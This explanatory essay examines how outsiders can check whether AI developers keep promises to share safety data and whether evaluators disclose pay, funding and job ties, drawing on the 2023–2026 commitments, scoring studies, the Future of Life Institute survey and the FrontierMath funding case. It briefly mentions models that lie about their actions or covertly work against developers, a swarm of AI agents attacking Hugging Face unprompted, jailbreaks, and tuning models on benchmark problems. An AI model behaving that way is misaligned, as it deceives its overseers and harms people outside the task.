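# How outsiders can check whether AI developers share promised safety data and whether evaluators' pay and job offers are disclosed

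## What was promised, and what it takes to check a promise

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release. For example, they may check whether a model can help someone break into a computer network or design a biological weapon, or whether it lies about what it has done. The companies run many of these tests themselves and publish a selection of the results in a system card, a document describing a model's tests, limits and safeguards. Because the company chooses which results to publish, readers have no obvious way to know what it left out.

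External evaluators, which are people or organisations outside a developer that test its models or review its safety practices, exist partly to close that gap. The field is small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide by one estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what advanced models can do and what risks follow. Apollo Research studies whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce is a nonprofit research group whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry body. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that designs and runs its own tests of advanced models, so that governments don't have to rely on companies' claims about what those models can do.

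Anyone who relies on these evaluators is relying on two promises. The data promise is the developer's promise to share safety data with the public, a government or an evaluator. Safety data means the records needed to judge a model's risk: test results, incident logs, training records, model versions and staff accounts. The disclosure promise is the developer's or evaluator's promise to disclose payments, shareholdings, job offers and in-kind support, such as free model use or early access.

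An evaluator's access to information and independence from the company can fail separately. An evaluator with no ties to a company may see only what the company chose to send, and write an honest report based on misleading information. Another may have full access but also a job lined up at the company. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists independent verification of companies' claims among the main benefits of outside testing, and attributes the legitimacy of that testing to evaluators' independence and lack of conflicts of interest. A conflict of interest here is any financial or personal tie that could reasonably be thought to sway an evaluator's judgement, whether or not it does.

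### Four sets of commitments, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have employees and outsiders test their models for flaws before release, to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to publish a report on every significant new model describing the model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. The public could check whether companies kept the last promise, and researchers have since scored them on it. The other promises are harder to check. The companies set no minimum for how much information they would share or how often, so one meeting a year would arguably satisfy that promise. They could also decide for themselves which models were "significant".

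The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 set a firmer deadline. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each framework would set out which risks the company considered intolerable and what it would do as a model approached them. It is easy to check whether a company published a framework by then. It is less clear what the company had to reveal afterwards, because the commitments made exceptions for information that was dangerous to publish or commercially sensitive, and promised governments further detail only where appropriate. Anthropic, which had made the promise itself, welcomed the commitments in its statement on the Paris summit and added that governments needed to enforce the transparency of the plans.

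The next pledges came on 12 September 2026, after a summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that every leading developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, who come from outside the company but work inside it with access to its internal systems and staff. He committed Anthropic to doing this "now", whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model.

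Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports some concrete terms. The evaluators would get a desk, a badge, company computers, direct access to employees, and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could publish without Anthropic deciding what their reports say. Anthropic could ask them to redact sensitive information before publication, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

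An evaluator would know within a week whether the badge worked, but the public would not, and could not tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hid a security detail or something embarrassing. "Employee-like" is also vague, since a company's employees do not all see the same things, and Amodei made the commitment without saying how many evaluators there would be or how long they would stay. Days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation*, Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no formal standard for embedded evaluators' access or reporting. Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors who sit alongside a bank's staff, but those supervisors answer to a regulator, while Anthropic invites its evaluators and directly pays the consulting firm Accenture, its first such partner.

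Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). A promise to match another promise is at least as vague as the original, and it leaves unclear which parts are being matched. Altman's longer statement a few days later, covered in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, did not clarify this. He wrote that OpenAI was "excited by ideas like independent auditors", which expresses interest but commits OpenAI to nothing that outsiders could check.

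On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a one-page voluntary document with no legal force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who attended but did not sign, although he had publicly welcomed "deliberate pacing" earlier that month.

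The signatories agreed to four layers of control, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, and empower an internal team to check whether the monitoring works. It is also to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses the same controls, and designate an independent board committee to receive the reports.

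The external auditor sees information that the signatories did not specify, and the board committee hears about it. None of the four layers includes a report to the public or the government, and none has a date. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories named no common auditor and no single method of testing. An outsider could ask each company to name its auditor and the directors on the committee, and check the answers. The document does not define the terms needed to judge whether the controls are "robust" or the auditor is "independent".

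When there are two promises of different strength, a company can also choose which one to meet. When OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, it presented the agreements as fulfilling the Accord. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, objects that this ignores Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had offered. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic.

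Between 2023 and 2026, commitments to share safety data shifted from relying mainly on publication to giving a few people access. Anyone can check online whether a company has published something, though what companies published was often thin. The people with access may see far more, but everyone else depends on what they are able and willing to report. This makes the promise to disclose evaluators' pay and job offers much more important, yet none of the terms above, from the four sets of commitments, requires anyone to reveal a payment, a shareholding or a job offer.

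Evaluators have done more of that work themselves. Six days after the pledges, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in a personal capacity. Under these conditions, evaluators disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest. No leading AI company owns or governs the evaluating organisation or does other significant business with it, and the organisation accepts no payment or reward that depends on what it finds. On data, the signatories replace "employee-like" access with a narrower standard: access to the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. They also want redactions to be time-limited and allowed only for a short list of reasons. The letter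 binds no company, but it shows how much more exact the September pledges could have been.

### Promise, record, access

An outsider can check whether someone kept a promise only if the promise is precise enough to be broken. The outsider, or somebody they trust, must also be able to see a record that would differ depending on whether the promise was kept.

In 2026, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' abilities in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four and reported this in a disclosure under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard of minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. The standard also includes guidance that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The public could learn of the missing day only because OpenAI had promised a specific number of days, SecureBio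 could count the days it received, and the standard gave it a place to report the count. If OpenAI had promised "adequate time", SecureBio could have reported only a complaint.

SecureBio's count was an independent record, one held by someone other than the party whose disclosure is being checked. Such records also help outsiders check the disclosure promise. When Anthropic and Accenture announced their evaluation partnership in September, their press releases did not mention that Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting the use of its AI tools in companies. NPR could point out the omission because evidence of that relationship existed outside the press releases. Without such evidence, outsiders could not have known that anything had been left out.

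How well a check works therefore depends a good deal on the kind of breach. Suppose a developer promises to publish a system card on the day it releases a model, but publishes it three weeks late. Both dates are public, so anyone can calculate the delay, and the developer can dispute only whether it matters.

A withheld file is harder to check for, because the outsider first has to learn that it exists. Even a long report can leave files out. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's concession that although Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A withheld file may still leave traces, such as a copy with a government agency or a test that staff mention in one document but never report on in another. An embedded evaluator who can search the company's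 systems has a fair chance of finding the file, while one who receives a folder of selected documents has almost none. Both could truthfully write that the company gave them safety data, so the terms of access belong in any published report.

An informal job offer can leave no written record. Suppose a senior researcher at a developer tells an evaluator over coffee that the team is hiring and that she should get in touch once the report is out. Only the two of them know, neither has much reason to mention it, and she may sincerely not regard it as an offer. Inspecting contracts, bank records or shareholdings would not reveal the conversation. If she joins the company a year later, her new job would not show when the conversation took place.

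The promise to share safety data is also harder to check when the evidence is spoken. Under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally vouches for it in a statement called an attestation.

People in this field move between employers, as one would expect. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the right expertise has probably crossed paths with the companies during their career. METR has disclosed that some staff and collaborators on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company staff. An outsider should therefore expect ties and check whether the evaluator has declared them.

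### How much a clean check is worth

If a check finds nothing, either there was nothing to find or the check missed something. Basic probability helps distinguish these two cases.

Let *p* be the chance, before anyone looks, that an evaluator has a hidden arrangement with the company it is evaluating. Let *d* be the chance that a check would reveal such an arrangement if it existed. Assume for now that the check never raises a false alarm. The check comes back clean in two situations: the arrangement exists and the check misses it, with probability *p*(1 − *d*), or there is no arrangement, with probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1 − *pd*. The chance that an arrangement exists despite the clean result is the first divided by the sum:

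*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose 20 of 100 evaluators have a hidden arrangement, so *p* = 0.2. A weak check that only asks evaluators to fill in a form catches 30% of those 20 (*d* = 0.3), exposing 6 and missing 14. That leaves 94 evaluators with clean results, and the chance that any one of them is hiding something is 14/94, or about 0.15, down from 0.20 before the check. A strong check with *d* = 0.9 exposes 18 and misses 2, which lowers the chance to 2/82, or about 0.02.

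| Chance that the check reveals a hidden arrangement (*d*) | Chance after a clean check, starting from 0.2 | Chance after a clean check, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The top row roughly describes the case of an oral job offer. A search of documents would almost never find one, so a search that finds nothing provides almost no evidence that no offer was made. The right-hand column is for a more suspicious reader. After a weak check, the trusting reader and the suspicious one still disagree almost as much as before, and both are being reasonable. After a strong check, both think a hidden arrangement is unlikely.

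Repeating a check helps only if the second check can catch what the first one missed. Two independent checks that each have a 30% chance of finding a hidden arrangement have a 51% chance of finding it between them. If neither finds anything, the probability that an arrangement exists falls from 0.2 to about 0.11. But if the second checker only rereads the form that the evaluator filled in for the first, *d* stays at 0.3 and the probability stays at 0.15, the same as after one check. Likewise, three organisations that vouch for an evaluator based on the same self-declaration provide no more evidence than one.

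A check can also raise false alarms. Suppose the weak check flags one in ten of the innocent evaluators, perhaps because it counts any past employment at a developer as suspect. Of the 100 evaluators, it now flags 6 who have a hidden arrangement and 8 who do not, so more than half of the people flagged are innocent. In a field this small, nearly everyone has worked with someone at a developer, and people will soon stop declaring their ties if a checker treats every tie as a scandal.

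The hard part in practice is estimating *d*. An outsider has to work it out from what the checker could see, such as whether the checker searched the systems or received a folder of chosen documents, and whether they saw a contract or only a summary. A developer or evaluator can also raise *d* by changing the promise. For example, they could promise a cooling-off period, a set time during which a person may not move between an evaluator and a company it evaluated. Under a twelve-month rule, an outsider no longer needs to know about private conversations, only where a person works, and people tend to announce their new jobs. Someone could still agree in private to start in month thirteen, but she would have to wait a year and rely on an unwritten promise.

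## Scoring companies on what they publish

Anyone can read a developer's website, though few outsiders can search its systems or read its contracts. The most thorough check of the 2023 White House promises based on published material is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored all 16 companies that had signed. Eight companies had joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

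The White House set out eight commitments in a three-page document but didn't say what a company would have to do to meet any of them. Wang and colleagues therefore split the commitments into 30 parts, each quoted from the document, and turned each part into a yes-or-no indicator. For example, one commitment covers empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children, so it became four indicators.

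The researchers scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, for a total of 480 scores. Two of them scored every one separately, with a source and a quotation for each decision. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team discussed the rest. The team counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks, news reports or other people's analysis.

Wang and colleagues reported an average score of 52% in the abstract they published in October 2025, and 53% in an earlier version. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

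Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief run it. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The paper's detailed table gives 23% because it credits Palantir, a data and defence software company, with all three weight-security indicators. That makes the total 11 points out of 48. Without Palantir's three points, it is 8 out of 48, or 17%. The lower figure fits better with the paper's statement that only Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting insider threats. Readers can find this small error because every score was released.

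### Scoring Google on what it tells governments

Google's score for sharing information with governments shows what counted as evidence. The companies had promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. To pass Wang and colleagues' test, a company must share information on one of these subjects that it has not made public. It must do so through a lasting arrangement in which it takes an active part, and the main purpose must be to make AI safer. Selling AI services to a government fails this test. Testifying to the Senate also fails, because the senators start the exchange and it ends with the hearing.

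The researchers then looked through Google's own publications, which mentioned conferences and other meetings but did not show whether Google had told officials anything it had not already told the public. The publications also did not describe a lasting arrangement, so the researchers gave Google a zero.

Anthropic scored a point on this indicator because it had an agreement under which the US AI Safety Institute, then the American government's testing body, received new models before and after their release. OpenAI, which had a similar agreement, was the only other company to score.

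Google's zero for sharing information with governments may well understate what it did. AI Lab Watch, a project in which the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman tracked developers' safety practices, had reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave outside groups access to two Gemini models before release. These groups apparently included the UK government's AI Security Institute. The access was shallow, since the testers got a system with its safety training intact and could not retrain it. Still, if the report was right, Google was letting a government test unreleased models.

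### What a missing document shows

A zero from Wang and colleagues can mean either that a company's documents fell short of the test or that the researchers found none. They acknowledge that a company can keep a promise without publishing proof. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company might also have good reasons for not publishing. A detailed account of how it protects its model weights could help someone steal them, and it may not be free to disclose what it has told a government.

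The researchers give a company no point for an indicator if it has published nothing about it. They think it is fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the companies made their promises in public and had spoken in favour of transparency. Each company can also raise its score by publishing more, and the researchers think most could do so without harming their security or profits. At least one company had published enough to earn the point for each of the three indicators on model weight security.

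This is a good defence of using the scores to measure disclosure, but a score of zero does not prove that a company broke a promise. How much an outsider should infer from a company's silence depends on what the company promised.

The calculation resembles the earlier one for clean checks. Let *k* be the chance, before anyone looks, that a company keeps a promise, and let *q* be the chance that a company keeping it would publish proof. Assume that a company breaking the promise publishes no convincing proof. If an outsider searches and finds nothing, the chance that the company is keeping the promise anyway is

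*k*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *kq*)

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws. A company can hardly run an open one in secret, because the outsiders have to know about it, so *q* might be 0.9. Starting from *k* = 0.5, silence lowers the chance that the bounty exists to 0.09. A company has little reason to advertise a programme for catching employees who might steal model weights, so *q* might be 0.2 there, and silence lowers the chance only from 0.5 to 0.44. These values of *q* are guesses, but *q* is surely higher for the bounty.

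By this reasoning, the results for bounties look worse than those for weight security, even though the average score was higher (34% against 17%). Eight companies scored zero on bounties, which surprised Wang and colleagues because companies that want outsiders to report flaws have every incentive to publicise the scheme. There are exceptions, such as Cohere, a Canadian developer, which had an invitation-only bounty programme but published too little about it to earn a point.

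Some of the points are as hard to interpret as the zeros. The highest average, 92%, was for marking audio and images as AI-made. Half of the 16 companies got these points by default because they made no models that produce audio or images. All 16 got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Wang and colleagues present this gap as one of their main findings. But they also counted membership as evidence for two of the 30 indicators, on sharing information with other companies and on exchanging information about risks. That could account for about 7 points of the 33-point gap. Membership is also weak evidence of sharing, since a company can join the forum and share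 little.

Loose wording creates the same problem. In 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the bounty programmes of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Stein-Perlman told Transformer that even a programme with such gaps "arguably complies with the commitment". Wang and colleagues gave all three companies the point for including AI systems in their existing programmes.

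### Google's late model card

A yes-or-no score at a single cut-off date doesn't measure lateness. A company that publishes its safety results three months after releasing a model gets the same point as one that publishes them on release day. When a promise has a deadline, an outsider can learn more by comparing timestamps.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 under the label "experimental", and within days anyone with a free account could use it. Google didn't publish a model card (also called a system card) with the release. It published a short one about three weeks later, in mid-April, and a fuller version at the end of the month. The model became generally available in June.

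In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. Google had said in April that it considered the March version an experimental release, had already tested the model for safety, and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. Google replied to the letter that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

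Timestamps show that the public used Gemini 2.5 Pro for about three weeks before Google published any model card for it, and Google did not deny this. The dispute was over whether an "experimental" model counted as a release under the promises, which timestamps cannot settle. The White House commitments had left that kind of judgement to the companies, so Google had some room to argue that it did not count. I think that is still a poor reading, because a model card is meant to tell people about a model's risks while they are using it, and the "experimental" label did not keep anybody from using this one.

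The dates also don't show what happened inside the company, such as when Google finished its own tests or whether outside testers had reported back before 25 March. An outsider would need the testers' own dates to find out. Wang and colleagues found while collecting documents that companies often remove them from their websites, so an archived copy of a page is better evidence than the live one.

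### Asking the companies directly

Companies' publications leave many gaps about outside testing, and one way to fill them is to ask the companies. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a twice-yearly scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. A panel of seven experts grades companies from A to F, using public documents and the companies' survey answers.

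One section of the survey covers the tests that outsiders ran before a model's release. The institute asks who the evaluators were, how long the longest continuous access lasted, and how deep the access went, from the ordinary product to the model's internal workings. It also asks who may publish the findings, whether the company limited the number of queries, and whether it logged what the evaluators typed. Since 2026 the institute has also asked about each evaluator's financial, governance and commercial ties to the company.

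Five companies took part in the December 2025 edition, which Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called "a win for transparency". One was Google, which answered questions about Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model whose card was late. According to its answers, as recorded by the Future of Life Institute, one outside evaluator had three to five weeks of continuous access before deployment, with the safety filters off. But Google gave the version as "Preview 05-06". If those numbers are a date, as they usually are in Google's version names, this was the 6 May model, which came six weeks after the public started using Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March. "Before deployment" would then mean before some later stage of the release, and the answer could be accurate without giving any information about testing before 25 March.

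For the July 2026 edition, the institute sent its questions to nine companies. Five replied: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and xAI did not reply, although xAI had answered before. Z.ai said it had not commissioned any independent testing of its model before release. The other four answered as follows.

| Question | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | Meta (Muse Spark) |
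|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest continuous access for any evaluator | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | No answer | No answer |
| Deepest access for any evaluator | A version without safety training or filters | Safety filters off | No answer | A version without safety training or filters |
| Who publishes the findings | Depends on the case: the evaluator, OpenAI or nobody | Google, in its own summary | The evaluator after Anthropic's review, or Anthropic in its own summary | No answer |
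| Ties to evaluators | Names three evaluators without financial ties | Pays evaluators, but not according to their findings | No answer | No answer |

Anthropic, which got the best overall grade, left most of these questions blank and referred the institute to its system cards for information on external testing. OpenAI gave the fullest answers.

The companies' answers on publication rights show that OpenAI has the final say over its system cards and Google over its model cards, although OpenAI lets evaluators check its summaries for mistakes. OpenAI also lets evaluators publish freely about tests they run independently on a released model. A confidentiality agreement covers anything they learned before the release, and they need OpenAI's approval to publish it. The only arrangement Google reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro was a summary it wrote itself.

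Comparing editions can show changes in what companies report. Google did not name its outside evaluators in 2025, but in 2026 it named three: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Over the same period, the longest access it reported fell from 3–5 weeks to 2–3 weeks. Z.ai's answer changed more. In 2025 it said it had worked with a research academy under China's industry ministry and that evaluators could publish without its approval. In 2026 it reported no independent testing. Its testing may have changed between models, or Z.ai may have decided that a government academy did not meet the survey's definition of independence.

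### Why the answers need another check

The survey asks for the longest access any evaluator had. A company that gives one evaluator three weeks and five others three days each can truthfully answer "more than two weeks". SecureBio's missing day with OpenAI's Astra model would not show up in that answer if another evaluator had longer access. The question about depth of access has the same flaw. It would be more informative to ask for the shortest and shallowest access, along with the name of the evaluator who got it.

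Companies also choose how to describe their ties. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR and the British and American governments' testing bodies had no financial ties to it. It then listed six evaluators with no governance ties, which were those three plus Apollo Research, SecureBio and the security company Irregular. Since the last three are only on the second list, they probably did have financial ties, most likely because OpenAI paid them for their work. Neither list includes FAR.AI or Gray Swan, which OpenAI said had tested its safeguards. OpenAI also gives evaluators free use of its models for testing, which it does not regard as a financial incentive.

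A company can contradict itself within one answer. The institute asked whether the model each company released was the same version that had gone through the final safety tests. Google ticked the option saying that it had changed the model afterwards and described all the changes in its documentation. But in the comment box it wrote that the changes were very minor and that it had not mentioned them in the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It pointed instead to a longer report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro. The institute's summary for its graders repeats the option that Google ticked and leaves out the comment. The graders also received the full survey answers, but anyone who read only the summary would have thought that Google had documented all the changes.

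The institute writes that it cannot independently verify individual companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". Outsiders can check some answers against an independent record. OpenAI told the institute that METR had published its own account of one evaluation and had said that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, and METR's report is public. But outsiders cannot check Google's assurance that its payments do not depend on what evaluators find, because they would need the contracts, or at least a statement from each evaluator.

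### The grades in mid-2026

No company did well in the July 2026 index. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The top three did somewhat better on sharing information, with a B+ for Anthropic and a B- for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Panel members used their own judgment to weigh the evidence and the institute averaged their grades, so small differences between companies mean little. The grades can't be compared directly with the percentages from Wang and colleagues, who looked only for evidence that companies had kept particular promises, because the institute also judges how safe a company's practices are.

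One row of the index bears directly on the data promise. The institute looked for companies that had hired independent experts to check the company's own tests for dangerous capabilities, including whether the results were accurate and whether the company had interpreted them properly. The entry for all nine companies is "Not mentioned". Several had let outsiders run separate tests, but an evaluator can do that without seeing the results of the company's tests.

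Z.ai admitted that it had commissioned no independent testing. The institute found no public mention of any by Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral, none of which answered the survey. All four got an F for risk assessment. For sharing information, Z.ai got a D, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, neither of which had replied. Many other things went into these grades, but a company looking at them would see little reward for an honest "no". Separate marks for "no", "no answer" and "yes, with evidence from the evaluator" would give companies more reason to reply and give readers more information than a single letter.

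Promises that change are also hard to score. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels, and some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have put anything lasting in its place. A company that weakens a promise can still score well against the new wording, so scorers need dated copies of both the old and new promises to catch the change.

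## Two benchmarks with undisclosed terms: FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena

Comparing old and new versions of a document can reveal undisclosed funding as well as weakened promises. In December 2024, a sentence added to the acknowledgements of the FrontierMath paper showed that OpenAI had helped create the benchmark, on which it had just announced a record score.

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a set of tasks for comparing AI models, from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, and the best models could solve only about 2% of them when Epoch introduced it in November 2024. A few months later, researchers found that Meta and other developers had been privately testing unreleased models on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by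 visitors' votes.

Neither benchmark measures safety. But the people running each supposedly neutral test had arrangements with the companies they were testing, and many people who relied on the scores did not know the terms.

### A new line in the acknowledgements

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it scored about 25% on FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch posted the fifth version of its FrontierMath paper, which included the sentence "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." The first four versions had not mentioned OpenAI. This account comes from *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Its author guessed from the dates that Epoch had agreed to keep OpenAI's role quiet until o3 was out.

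One commenter objected that "support in creating the benchmark" could mean many things besides money. The acknowledgement also left out who owned the problems and who could see them. The poster had heard only second-hand that OpenAI had both the problems and the answers.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch confirmed in a reply that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and could see much of the dataset, and that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing either fact until around the launch of o3. Besiroglu called the lack of transparency a mistake and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

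Epoch then published a formal account, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement and had asked for it before the November announcement, but OpenAI agreed only ahead of the o3 announcement. Epoch then named OpenAI in a new acknowledgement, without explaining what the company owned or could see. According to a dated log by bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, Besiroglu apologised publicly on 24 January, five weeks after that acknowledgement.

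Anyone checking the paper for conflicts of interest in November would have found nothing about OpenAI. Asking Epoch to fill in a disclosure form would not have helped much either, because its contract barred it from naming its funder.

### What the mathematicians knew

Epoch paid contributors roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem, according to *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*. Contributors signed confidentiality agreements and were not to discuss the problems by email or work on them in online tools such as Overleaf and Colab. The LessWrong poster believed that most contributors expected the questions and answers to stay fully private, with only Epoch running the test. A news article in November had also reported that the questions were unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them.

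Meanwhile, one of those companies had most of the questions and answers. The poster believed that even some of the paper's named authors did not know OpenAI was paying for it.

The contract only partly explains why contributors did not know who was funding the work. It barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI, but Epoch acknowledged that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch had told some of them about funding from an AI laboratory, but not systematically. This poor communication kept many contributors from learning that a company was involved at all.

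Several commenters thought that some mathematicians had contributed to FrontierMath to help the world notice dangerous advances in AI, and would not have wanted to give a developer a better way to measure its own progress. Others thought the benefit of informing the public outweighed that harm. Contributors could not weigh the two without knowing who would get their work.

### What OpenAI could see

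OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned holdout set of 50 problems. Epoch would keep those to itself so that it could test models on problems whose solutions no developer had.

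When OpenAI announced its score, the holdout set did not exist. Besiroglu's reply gave the impression that it did, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it. He added that Epoch had not verified the 25% score and could not vouch for it until it ran its own test. He personally believed that the score was legitimate and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it.

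If a model has memorised some of the 250 solutions its developer could see, it should do better on those problems than on the 50 in the holdout set, provided the two groups are equally hard. But 50 problems is a small sample. For a model that solves 25% of problems, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 6 percentage points on 50 problems and about 3 on 250, so the gap between the two scores would have to reach about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Widespread memorisation would show up, but a gain of 5 points would probably go unnoticed.

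The ban on using the problems for training was only a "verbal agreement", in Besiroglu's words. Commenters told him to get it in writing. One contributor doubted this would help much, because outsiders couldn't easily check whether OpenAI had complied, and companies sometimes train on data without noticing. Another commenter replied that a written promise would at least create a legal risk if a whistleblower later showed that OpenAI had broken it. That seems right. A written agreement would also define what counted as a breach, though it wouldn't make one easier to detect.

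An agreement about training also doesn't cover using the problems to guide development. A developer can run the benchmark on many small experimental models and keep only the changes that raise the score, without training on any of the problems. Several commenters worried about this more than about memorisation. The holdout set would do little to catch it, because a model that has become better at this type of problem should also improve on the 50 hidden ones.

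Besiroglu said that OpenAI employees had publicly described FrontierMath as a "strongly held out" evaluation set and that this matched Epoch's understanding. An OpenAI employee also gave the company's side in an update that bruce logged. But the evidence of how OpenAI used the problems would be in its own training and testing logs.

Epoch ran o3 itself after OpenAI released the model to the public in April 2025. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the model scored lower than OpenAI had announced. The likely reason is that OpenAI had used a version with more computing power than the one it released. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had mentioned "aggressive test-time compute settings" when he announced the result. The lower score is therefore not evidence of cheating, but it shows how little people can learn from a developer's own score about the product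 they will get.

### What Epoch discloses now

In January 2025, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to tell the public without being asked. Its disclosure practice has changed. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists its work for OpenAI developing FrontierMath in 2024/25 and two more projects in 2026, an audit of the FrontierMath data and a tool for checking answers to a related set of unsolved problems. The page also names projects with Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and discloses that Epoch invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks.

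The page gives exact amounts for most donations, such as $22,732,096 from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. It gives no amounts for the company contracts, and Epoch says it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Readers know that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath but not how much. A LessWrong commenter guessed $400,000 to $2 million based on Epoch's job adverts and its rates per problem, but assumed about 1,000 problems, while OpenAI had commissioned 300.

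Our World in Data's chart *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), which reuses the scores, also includes a note that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. This note is more useful than a statement on Epoch's website, because most people who see a chart of the scores will never look up who paid for the test.

### Asking hidden models who they are

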